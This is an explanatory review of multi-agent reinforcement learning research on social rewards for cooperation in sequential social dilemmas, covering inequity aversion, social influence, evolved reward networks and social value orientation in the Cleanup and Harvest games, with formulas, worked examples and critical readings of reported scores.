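# Social rewards for cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

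## Why self-interested learning agents fail to cooperate: the problem as it stood by 2018

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs, called agents, at once by trial and error in a shared environment. When each agent learns to maximize its own reward, the group often depletes a shared resource or neglects a shared task, and every agent ends up with less than if they had cooperated. From 2018 on, researchers, mostly at DeepMind and MIT, tried to fix this by adding a social term to each agent's reward that depends on how the other agents fare or what they do.

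### Several learners in one world

An agent in this work is usually a neural network that steers one figure around a grid. At each step it receives an observation (an image of the squares near the figure, not the whole map), picks an action such as stepping forward or turning, and receives a reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted sum of future rewards,

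r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A common setting is 0.99. That sounds patient, but at 0.99 a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now, and a point 500 steps away for less than 0.01.

When several agents share an environment, what happens next depends on all of their actions. Most researchers in this field nevertheless let each agent learn independently from its own observations and reward, with the other agents treated as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describe this as a kind of bounded rationality in which no agent reasons about how the others are learning. As a result, each agent's environment keeps changing as the others change their behavior.

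### Social dilemmas, from one move to many steps

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the textbook case. Game theorists usually group two milder games with it, and the payoffs below, which Leibo and colleagues use, show how the three differ.

| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Cooperate against a defector (S) | Defect against a cooperator (T) | Both defect (P) | Motive to defect |
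|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |

"Greed" means that T > R, so exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with them. "Fear" means that P > S, so defecting against a defector yields a higher payoff than cooperating with them. A game counts as a social dilemma if at least one of these holds and if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S. The last inequality means that steady cooperation yields more than taking turns at exploiting each other.

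Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperation in real situations is a property of a whole policy, not a single action, and they defined a sequential social dilemma accordingly. For a game that lasts many steps, they sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones, play them against each other, and put the average returns in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table satisfies the inequalities that define a social dilemma in matrix games.

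"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" (Leibo et al., 2017) studies two games for two players. In Gathering, players collect apples and can use a beam to knock each other out of play for a while. In Wolfpack, they hunt prey and earn more if both are nearby at the catch. Larger neural networks made the agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Payoffs alone would not predict this difference, since both games can yield Prisoner's Dilemma tables. In Gathering, defecting means hitting a moving rival, which is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, cooperating means hunting as a pair, which is harder to learn than hunting alone. How hard each behaviour is to learn therefore matters a good deal, but a payoff table doesn't include it.

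A two-by-two table also cannot represent games with more than two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore defined social dilemmas for larger groups using the Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The diagram plots a player's payoff from cooperating, C(n), and from defecting, D(n), against n, the number of other players who cooperate. A game with N players is a dilemma if C(N−1) is higher than both D(0) and C(0), and if D(n) is higher than C(n) at small n (fear), large n (greed), or both. Hughes and colleagues call the dilemma *intertemporal* if defecting is also the best choice over any sufficiently short horizon, so that the damage comes after the immediate gain.

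### Cleanup and Harvest

Most of the evidence in this literature comes from two games. In the versions that Hughes and colleagues used, five agents play, each apple is worth 1 point, and every agent has a beam that takes 50 points from any agent it hits and 1 point from the sender. The games have no other extrinsic rewards, which are rewards that come from the game itself.

Harvest is a commons in which an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples are within two squares of its spot. With none, it never grows back. The chance per step is 0.005 with one neighbour, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. On average, a spot in a dense patch refills after about 20 steps and a spot with a single neighbour after about 200, in an episode that lasts 1,000. Cooperating means picking from the dense patches and leaving the last apples unpicked.

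Cleanup is a public goods game. Apples grow in an orchard, but only if a river some distance away is clean enough. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up and reaches zero at that level. Each episode begins with waste just above that level, so no apples grow until an agent goes to the river and cleans it, and an agent can't pick apples while it is there.

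To check that these games really are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues had to create cooperators and defectors artificially. In Harvest they barred some agents from picking in sparse areas; in Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. The resulting diagrams had the shape of a social dilemma. In *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew new diagrams using trained policies. Open-field Harvest shows fear, because one defector is enough to ruin the patches for everybody. Cleanup shows greed, because apples grow only when there are at least three cleaners, and once there are enough, an agent does better by staying in the orchard. Such checks are useful because a game can look like a dilemma without being one. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) tested games from Melting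 Pot, a widely used suite of multi-agent games, and found that only some of them qualify.

### Two obstacles for selfish learners

Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why agents fail at these games. The first is collective action. Enough agents have to change their behaviour together, because restraint by a single agent mostly benefits the others, who may eat the apple it leaves at the next step. The second is temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which past action caused a present gain or loss. Eating an apple brings a reward immediately, but the bare patch left behind slightly reduces reward at each of several hundred later steps. By then, the agent and its four neighbours have each taken several hundred other actions.

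An earlier version of Harvest helps separate the effect of delayed damage from the effect of damage shared with others. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) first put one agent alone on a small map where careless picking could exhaust the apples. It learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible route. Delay alone therefore need not prevent sustainable harvesting when the agent that does the damage also bears all of it.

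Things went differently with twelve agents on a larger map. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at finding apples, and every agent's harvest fell as a result. At the low point, around episode 1,500, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as at the very start, when they moved at random.

### What the scores measure

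Perolat and colleagues concluded from this that one agent's reward is a poor measure of the state of the group. They proposed several other measures, which later work adopted.

- *Collective return* is the extrinsic reward of all agents in an episode, added up.
- The *equality score* is 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), where Rᵢ is the return of agent i and N the number of agents. The fraction is the Gini coefficient. If all earn the same the score is 1; if one agent out of five takes everything it is 0.2.
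- *Sustainability* is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. It is low if they empty the field early.

For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues also count the waste that agents remove.

A high collective return in Harvest does not necessarily mean that agents have learned restraint. In the experiment with twelve agents, returns recovered after the collapse to slightly above their starting level. In that version, the beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps, without a fine, and the agents had learned to use it on each other. The apples lasted because fewer agents were harvesting at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues switched the beam off, the agents harvested much less sustainably. When they gave it to only one agent, that agent held a territory and kept it productive, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest. Walls that made territories easier to guard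 also made returns more unequal. Nine years later, in *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) still look for other mechanisms because sustainability in Harvest came from excluding competitors.

Switching from time-outs to fines closes that route, since a fined agent stays on the map (though each hit takes 51 points off the collective return). Another remains open, because an agent may never learn to pick apples. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) report runs of Harvest in which this happened to one agent. Collective return in those runs was very high, because four agents exhaust the field less easily than five. They excluded such runs, as Hughes and colleagues had done, and also reported collective return multiplied by the equality score. Excluding them is defensible, but the published Harvest returns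 are therefore averages over only the remaining runs.

### Paying agents for each other's success

If selfish rewards produce these failures, the obvious remedy is to change the reward. Designers can do this by adding an intrinsic reward, which is an extra term in what an agent learns to maximise. Researchers had mostly used intrinsic rewards to encourage curiosity in single agents. The social intrinsic rewards of 2018 penalise unequal rewards between agents or reward an agent for affecting what others do. An earlier, simpler idea was to count other agents' rewards as part of an agent's own.

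In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) gave an agent the utility (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward. The agent is selfish at α = 0 and in effect maximises the pair's total at α = 0.5. In their Stag Hunt, two agents who hunt together earn 2 each, foraging always earns 1, and hunting alone earns a bad payoff g.

Suppose g is −2, and let p be the probability an agent assigns to its partner hunting. A selfish agent hunts if 2p − 2(1 − p) is at least 1, that is, if p is at least 0.75. An agent with α = 0.5 values a hunter-forager pairing at −0.5 in either role, so it hunts if 2p − 0.5(1 − p) is at least −0.5p + (1 − p), that is, if p is at least 0.375. The threshold is half as high because the agent also counts the harm to a partner whom it leaves to hunt alone. Once this agent hunts more often, a selfish partner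 learns that hunting brings more reward than foraging.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player games of this type, one sufficiently prosocial agent is enough to bring both players to the good outcome. In their two-player simulations, one prosocial agent did almost as well as two.

The result does not generalize far. With five players all interacting with one another, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's payoff, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. More importantly, a Stag Hunt involves fear but not greed, so neither player has a reason to stop hunting once both are doing it. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that in a dilemma with greed, a selfish partner may exploit the prosocial agent. They add that rewards that depend on what other agents do are noisier, which can slow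 learning.

Making every agent prosocial, by rewarding each with the group's total, removes greed because no agent can gain at the group's expense, but a learning problem remains. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) had described this problem for teams with a single shared reward. An agent that learns on its own from the team's score receives "spurious" rewards, which teammates earned out of its sight and which are unrelated to what it just did. When one central learner controls the whole team, a *lazy agent* can appear. In the paper's example, one player on a two-player football team has become the better scorer. Shots by the weaker player lower the team's expected score, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

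Hughes and colleagues cite this problem and add three objections. Agents may not have access to the group's reward, for example for privacy reasons, and agents that learn from a group reward overfit to their particular partners. They also say that a group reward assumes away what they wanted to study, which is how altruism could arise in individuals. This last objection is about their research aims and is not evidence that group reward fails.

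In the supplement to their paper, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent its own reward plus η times the sum of the others' rewards, and searched for the best η between 0 and 2. It was 0.85 in both games. With five agents earning equally, this means over three quarters of each agent's reward comes from what the others earn. Collective return rose in both games, but the equality score was extremely low. In Cleanup, they found no solution with a collective return above 20 points in which every agent earned something, while their purely selfish baseline reached 89. Whether this counts as failure depends on the goal, since maximizing the group's total may require an agent that only cleans and never eats.

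Later results are kinder to sharing. Guo and colleagues varied how much a point for another agent counts relative to a point for oneself, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (everyone shares one common reward), and measured the average return:

| Weight on others' reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1260 | 1780 | 1310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open field | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |

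These scores come from different versions of the games and a different learning algorithm, so they can't be compared with the 89 above. Within the table, a fully common reward scores far higher than a selfish one in both games. This is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim by Hughes and colleagues that simply optimising group reward is "ineffective". In open-field Harvest, no lower weight does better. In Clean Up, half-sharing does best. Guo and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, since an agent that keeps some individual reward can still tell which of its actions led to it. Results at 0.5 and 0.75 vary a lot between runs, so the exact weight that works best is uncertain.

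All of these schemes need each agent to see the others' rewards or receive a share of them. This is easy to arrange in a simulator but may be difficult elsewhere. Two social rewards followed, inequity aversion and social influence, and only inequity aversion still has this requirement.

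## Inequity aversion and social influence, 2018 to 2019

Inequity aversion came to reinforcement learning from experiments with people. When groups play a public goods game for money, about 73 per cent of subjects contribute nothing in the last round. When they can also pay to fine each other, contributions stay high, and in one such experiment about 80 per cent of subjects contributed everything they had. The option shouldn't matter to selfish players, since paying for a fine only makes them poorer. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explained the difference by assuming that some people dislike unequal payoffs. In their model, player i in a group of n has the utility

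Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n−1) · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n−1) · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is the player's own payoff and j runs over the other players. The weight α sets how much it hurts to earn less than others (disadvantageous inequity), and β how much it hurts to earn more (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues nickname these envy and guilt.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at most α and lies between 0 and 1. With two players, someone with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer opponent. At β = 1, they would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible. They set no upper limit on α, the weight on envy. A player with α = 4 gives up a dollar if that costs a richer opponent at least 1.25 dollars, and some people reject nearly equal offers in bargaining games. To match such experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed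 values of α from 0 to 4 and of β from 0 to 0.6.

In the model, envy makes cooperation harder when players can't punish, because contributors resent the free riders and stop contributing. If players can punish, a single envious player may be enough to make everybody contribute, because that player's threat to fine free riders is credible. One of the conditions is that the punisher loses less than α/((n−1)(1+α)) points for each point taken from someone else, which is about 0.21 for five players and α = 5. The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest is far below this limit, at 0.02 points lost per point taken. The theorem covers a game with one round of contributions, so it proves nothing about grid games, but it suggests testing whether envy helps cooperation in them when agents can fine each other.

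### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs. In a grid game, two agents who each eat an apple every ten steps are equally well off, but at almost any step where one is eating, the other is not. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which old rewards fade:

eᵢᵗ = γλ · eᵢᵗ⁻¹ + rᵢᵗ

Here rᵢᵗ is the extrinsic reward of agent i at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how fast the total fades. At each step, the agent then learns from

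uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0)

The last term of the formula Hughes and colleagues published has a misprint that makes it compare agent j's smoothed reward with itself. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula correctly.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a smoothed reward of 2 and the other four have 6. The poor agent trails each of the others by 4, so its penalty is 5/4 × 16 = 20. Each rich agent leads only the poor agent, by 4, so its penalty is 0.05/4 × 4 = 0.05.

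A guilt weight of β = 0.05 can cancel the reward from an apple worth 1, because the smoothed totals persist and the agent is penalized at every step until its lead fades. If γλ = 0.95 and an agent is ahead of everybody, one more apple adds 1 to its lead now, 0.95 at the next step, 0.90 at the one after, and about 20 in all. Multiplied by β, the penalties add up to about 1, which equals the apple's reward. The weights are therefore not comparable with those that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for people.

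### Guilt for Cleanup, envy for Harvest

Guilt acts directly on defectors by making it less rewarding to get further ahead. Envy acts indirectly, by giving other agents a reason to use the fining beam. In the example above, suppose the poor agent fines a rich one. The poor agent loses 1 point and drops to 1, while its target drops from 6 to −44. The poor agent now trails three agents by 5 each, so its penalty falls from 20 to 18.75. This reduction of 1.25 is slightly more than the point it lost, and the penalty stays lower at later steps too. A selfish agent gets no such benefit from fining. Defectors learn that overharvesting tends to lead to a loss of 50 points.

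Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately, and each worked well in only one of the games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned a division of labour in which two of them consistently cleaned the river, and they earned a collective return well above that of selfish agents. Envy did not help in this game. In Harvest, guilt in all five agents helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent policed the others, but the fines used up a large part of what the group gained from the extra apples.

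Guilt works better than fines in Cleanup because an agent penalized for being ahead can reduce that penalty fastest by cleaning the water, which grows apples for the others to eat. Fining an agent in the orchard doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it. In Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples alone, and guilt is a noisy signal of when to do that because who is ahead depends on which apples happen to be nearby. Fines work better there because other agents can impose them exactly when and where an agent takes too much.

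Hughes and colleagues support this with a simple short-run model in which cooperators earn c and defectors earn more, d. If a share s of the group cooperates and guilt has weight g, a defector's payoff falls to d − g(d − c)s, which is lower than c only if s is greater than 1/g. Guilt can therefore sustain existing cooperation but can't start it. Early in training, agents in Cleanup clean often enough to provide some cooperators, whereas agents in Harvest first learn to overharvest. Since s can't exceed 1, guilt can push a defector's payoff below c only if g is greater than 1. The weight in the experiments was 0.05, so the argument presumably relies on guilt building up over many steps.

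If inequity aversion works by giving agents an early signal of later damage, delaying that signal should remove the benefit. Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the guilt signal in Cleanup and the envy signal in Harvest, and the benefit disappeared in both cases. This is good evidence for their view that inequity aversion helps with temporal credit assignment, and does not merely give agents a general preference for equality.

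These rewards also encouraged other behavior in three small games with two players in separate rooms. Guilty agents pressed a button that sent their own apples to the other player, although this could only lower their extrinsic reward. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed the richer player's apples, with no gain to themselves. Envy produces cooperation in Harvest because the agents who are ahead there tend to be the ones doing damage, but it doesn't have this effect when an agent is ahead for a harmless reason.

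The method also requires the designer to let every agent see every other agent's smoothed reward and to choose how many agents feel guilt or envy. Selfish agents can easily exploit guilty ones. Hughes and colleagues also list as a weakness that their agents react to outcomes rather than predictions, so they can mistake luck for greed. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by comparing discounted future returns. Its agents valued others' returns as well as equality, and in both Cleanup and Harvest they earned more than inequity-averse agents and shared it more equally.

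### Rewarding an agent for changing what others do

Jaques and colleagues wanted a social reward that didn't require agents to see each other's rewards, so theirs depends only on actions. Agent k's total reward is a weighted sum of its extrinsic reward and an influence reward, which measures how differently agent j would act if k had done something else.

The calculation has three steps. First, take the probabilities of j's possible actions given what k actually did. Next, work out the same probabilities for the other actions k could have taken, and average them all, weighting each by how likely k was to take it. The result is how j would behave if it knew nothing of k's choice. Finally, measure how far the first set of probabilities is from the average:

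cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ Σₐ p(aⱼ | a, sⱼ) p(a | sⱼ) ]

Here, sⱼ is the situation as j sees it, and the inner sum runs over k's possible actions a. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose k waves or stands still, each with probability 0.5. If k waves, j goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If k stands still, these probabilities are reversed. On average j goes left half the time, so k's reward for waving is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). The reward for standing still is the same. If j ignores k, j's probabilities are the same whatever k does, and the reward is zero.

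Averaged over k's actions, this reward equals the *mutual information* between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. An agent that always does the same thing therefore earns nothing, no matter how closely others watch it. Rewards for individual actions can be very uneven, because a rare, informative action earns a lot. If k waves only a tenth of the time and j responds as before, k earns about 1.24 nats for each wave and about 0.025 for each step of standing still.

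### Visible actions, messages and a learned model

In their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues made some of the five agents influencers. The influencers acted first, the others could see their actions, and the training program read the other agents' action probabilities directly from their networks. The control agents could see each other's actions but got no influence reward. Seeing actions improved collective return by itself, but adding the influence reward eventually raised it significantly further in both games.

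In one Cleanup run, for example, the single influencer moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the other agents wandered around waiting for apples to grow. A neighbour that couldn't see the apple could infer that there was one when the influencer set off, and an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet when the influencer stayed still or turned away from the orchard. The influencer had in effect learned a two-symbol code. This is expected from the arithmetic above, since an agent's movements are informative when it mostly stands still.

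The second experiment gave agents a message channel. At every step each agent chose one of a few symbols with no preset meaning, and all the others received it at the next step. Selfish agents usually fail to learn to use such a channel, and the control agents showed almost no sign of coordinating through it. When Jaques and colleagues trained the choice of symbol with the influence reward, symbols matched the speaker's actions more consistently, and listeners sometimes responded to them. An agent's influence rose above its average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the messages on influence alone, with no reward for apples.

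Both of these experiments needed access to other agents' networks during training. The third avoided this by giving each agent a second network that learned to predict the other agents' next actions from their previous actions and the agent's own view. The agent used these predictions to compute its own influence reward. Jaques and colleagues counted influence only on agents within view, because predictions about agents out of view were less reliable. Agents that trained the prediction network without an influence reward already did better than selfish agents, and adding the reward improved results further.

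### What the scores support

Jaques and colleagues report these final collective returns. The figures for inequity aversion come from the earlier work of Hughes and colleagues.

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, learned model | 392 | 588 |

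Every version of influence beats selfish agents in both games, but none beats inequity aversion in both. Compared with inequity aversion, the learned model is 43 per cent ahead in Cleanup and 22 per cent behind in Harvest, while basic influence is 31 per cent behind in Cleanup and 43 per cent ahead in Harvest.

Jaques and colleagues present it as impressive that influence agents outscored inequity-averse ones without seeing other agents' rewards. That is fair for the learned model in Cleanup, but the two versions that won in Harvest read the other agents' policies during training, an assumption hardly weaker than seeing their rewards. The Harvest comparison also includes the fines that envious agents impose, so it understates how well envy preserved the apples.

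The scores are also somewhat inflated. For each method, Jaques and colleagues searched over many settings and reported the best one, averaged over five random seeds. They searched the shared settings equally for all methods, but influence has additional settings to tune, such as its weight, the number of influencers and the measure of divergence. The best Cleanup setting for basic influence also rewarded the agents being influenced, which is a different incentive from the one the paper is about. The Harvest figures exclude runs in which only four agents picked apples. However, influence stayed ahead of the selfish and control agents when Jaques and colleagues averaged over the best five settings, and also when they multiplied return by equality. Influence probably helped in these experiments, but the exact size of the gains is less certain.

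### Influence can also be harmful

The influence formula doesn't include the other agent's welfare. If agent k waves to point out an apple and agent j turns left, k earns 0.37 nats. If k aims a fining beam and j turns left to escape, k earns the same reward, given the same probabilities. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why rewarding influence would lead to cooperation.

In a small demonstration by Jaques and colleagues, one agent is trapped in a box, and another can either open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples outside. Once training had settled, selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, usually within the first few steps. This confirms that the reward does what the formula implies. It is weak evidence that influence is prosocial, because freeing the other agent was the most effective way to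 change its behaviour in this environment. A game in which one agent could lock another up would be a more demanding test.

They accept that influence may be non-cooperative, depending on the task and on how the designer weighs it against extrinsic reward. Their answer is stronger for messages, because a listener can ignore a symbol. Since the listener's movements are trained only on extrinsic reward, it should learn to respond only to symbols that help it get more reward, so a speaker must send useful symbols to influence it. Consistent with this, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, though agents that play well may simply be better at using messages.

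The argument depends on repeated play, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge. A speaker that misleads its listeners loses influence over time because they learn to stop responding, but they have no chance to learn this in a single encounter. The argument also doesn't carry over to physical actions, since an agent can't ignore a neighbour that is blocking its path or about to fine it.

### Tests by other groups

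There are few independent tests, and none of those described here closely repeats the original training. Both DeepMind papers used the A3C learning algorithm. The open-source version of the two games, which Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques first developed, includes results only for PPO, a different algorithm, run without tuning. The documentation in timf34's copy, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, lists A3C as untested.

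In the Utrecht master's thesis *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) trained agents in both games with and without intrinsic rewards. With PPO, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that these rewards changed the outcome, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. Heemskerk did not tune the settings, so this mainly shows that the gains don't appear automatically.

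Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) made a more careful comparison in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, tuning each method. They trained groups of five agents with PPO and gave all five the influence reward. In Cleanup, influence was only marginally better than selfishness and about as good as plain curiosity, a reward for reaching situations the agent predicts badly. In Harvest, most methods scored about the same. But Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, while in the first experiment of Jaques and colleagues, the weight on influence was still rising over the first 20 to 350 million steps. The 2023 comparison therefore tested whether influence helps agents learn quickly, and it mostly didn't.

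The link with curiosity suggests that influence may help partly by making agents explore, regardless of its social content. The later *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines ideas from curiosity and influence in a reward for exploring as a group. Influence has a mixed record as an exploration bonus. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) compared it with the paper's own method and two others on tasks where two agents must cooperate to earn any reward. It came third of four at pushing a heavy box, with results that varied widely between runs. It came last at getting both agents through a door into the same room, succeeding 25 per cent of the time against 68 per cent for the best method.

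## Social value orientation and agents that differ, 2019 to 2026

Hughes and colleagues chose by hand which agents got envy or guilt and how heavily to weight each. The best choice differed between Cleanup and Harvest, so any new game would need a new search. Researchers therefore looked for ways to find the social term automatically, and asked whether all agents in a group should have the same term.

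### Evolving the social reward

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hand-set formula with a tiny neural network that computes the agent's intrinsic reward. Its inputs are the recent rewards of all five players, smoothed over time much as in inequity aversion. Two hidden nodes each take a weighted sum of the inputs and pass it on if it is positive, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the two results. The network has 14 adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on extrinsic plus intrinsic reward, while an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the 14 numbers more slowly, by copying networks that score well and mutating the copies.

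The outcome depends on how evolution scores a network. If each agent has its own reward network and evolution selects on that agent's own return, selfish networks spread. In a Cleanup group with four agents that clean and one whose network ignores the others, the fifth eats the most apples, so evolution copies its network until nobody cleans. The experiments fit this argument. Agents without any reward network ended up with about 0 points per episode in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Individually evolved networks did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.

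Wang and colleagues solved this by giving all five players in an episode the same reward network and scoring that network on the group's total return. They still selected each policy on its own return. A network can no longer score higher by making its player more selfish than the others, because they all share it. Groups with a shared network did as well as inequity-averse agents with hand-set weights. Individual networks also worked well when Wang and colleagues grouped cooperative agents together, but this requires a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent is, such as the number of steps it spent cleaning.

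The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two nodes lost almost all its influence, and Wang and colleagues infer that agents needed only to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both nodes kept large weights with opposite signs, perhaps because agents there also had to keep each other from overharvesting. This is some evidence that no single social preference suits every dilemma. The method takes a lot of computation because it trains a population of 50 agents, and it requires every agent to know everyone's rewards.

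Another way to set the strength of a social term is to measure it in people. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) estimated a guilt weight of 1.118 from the happiness ratings of 40 people in a lottery task. Agents trained with this weight chose the safe option in 45.9 per cent of rounds, close to the 48.4 per cent for humans. However, the weight has a standard error of 7.39 (p = 0.44), so the data are compatible with a guilt weight of zero. Each result also comes from a single training seed.

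### A target split between self and others

Within each group, the shared networks gave every agent the same preference. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether groups do better if their members differ. They started from interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978. In this theory, people transform the payoffs set by a game's rules (the *given matrix*) based on how much they care about their own and others' outcomes, then act on the result (the *effective matrix*).

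In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Leibo and colleagues, which has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish player always does better by defecting. Under the same rules, cooperation is always better for an altruist who counts only the other player's payoff, because cooperating is worth 3 rather than 0 against a cooperator and 4 rather than 1 against a defector.

Psychologists call a person's preference about such splits their social value orientation, or SVO. McKee and colleagues express it as an angle. At each step, an agent's *reward angle* is

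θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and the agent learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ* − θ|

where rᵢ is its extrinsic reward, θ* its target angle and w a weight. A target of 0 degrees is selfish, 45 degrees means earning as much as the others do on average, and 90 degrees is altruistic. As in inequity aversion, the rewards in the angle are smoothed totals.

Suppose an agent's own reward is 2 and the others average 6. The ratio of their average to its reward is 3, so the reward angle is 71.6 degrees. If the target is 45 degrees, the gap is 26.6 degrees, or 0.46 radians, and with w = 0.2 the penalty is about 0.09. This assumes the formula uses radians. In degrees, the penalty would be 5.3 per step, which would far exceed the reward for apples. An agent with a reward of 20 gets the same penalty if the others average 60, because only the ratio matters.

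Under this formula, an agent with a target of 90 degrees avoids the penalty completely if it earns nothing while the others earn anything at all, so the penalty gives it no reason to help them earn more. Guo and colleagues observed that altruistic SVO agents in Harvest sometimes avoid picking apples so that others can have them, which leaves apples unused. Groups of these agents earned 255 in open-field Harvest, compared with 420 for agents that shared one common reward.

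Targets above 45 degrees also conflict with each other. An agent reaches such a target only if it earns less than the others do on average, which can't be true of every agent at once. In a group of altruists, some agents therefore have to collect the apples and miss their targets.

### What diversity contributes

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. They used Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch survives as long as one apple remains in it. For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four for each target (0, 45 and 90 degrees). They also trained 80 mixed populations, with targets drawn from normal distributions with means from 15 to 75 degrees and standard deviations from 5.6 to 11.3 degrees.

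| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
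| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists had the highest collective return in HarvestPatch, but a small number of agents got most of it. McKee and colleagues see this as a form of the lazy agent problem, in which most agents serve the group and a few specialize in eating. Mixed populations with a mean of 75 degrees earned a quarter less in HarvestPatch but shared the return far more equally. In Cleanup, they earned more than three times as much as uniform altruists and shared it more equally. McKee and colleagues had tuned w on uniform altruists, so the choice of w can't explain the mixed populations' advantage.

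McKee and colleagues also compared median returns, which are low if most agents earn little. The average median was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 and 4.2 respectively in Cleanup. Both differences are statistically significant, and they conclude that diversity produces more general policies.

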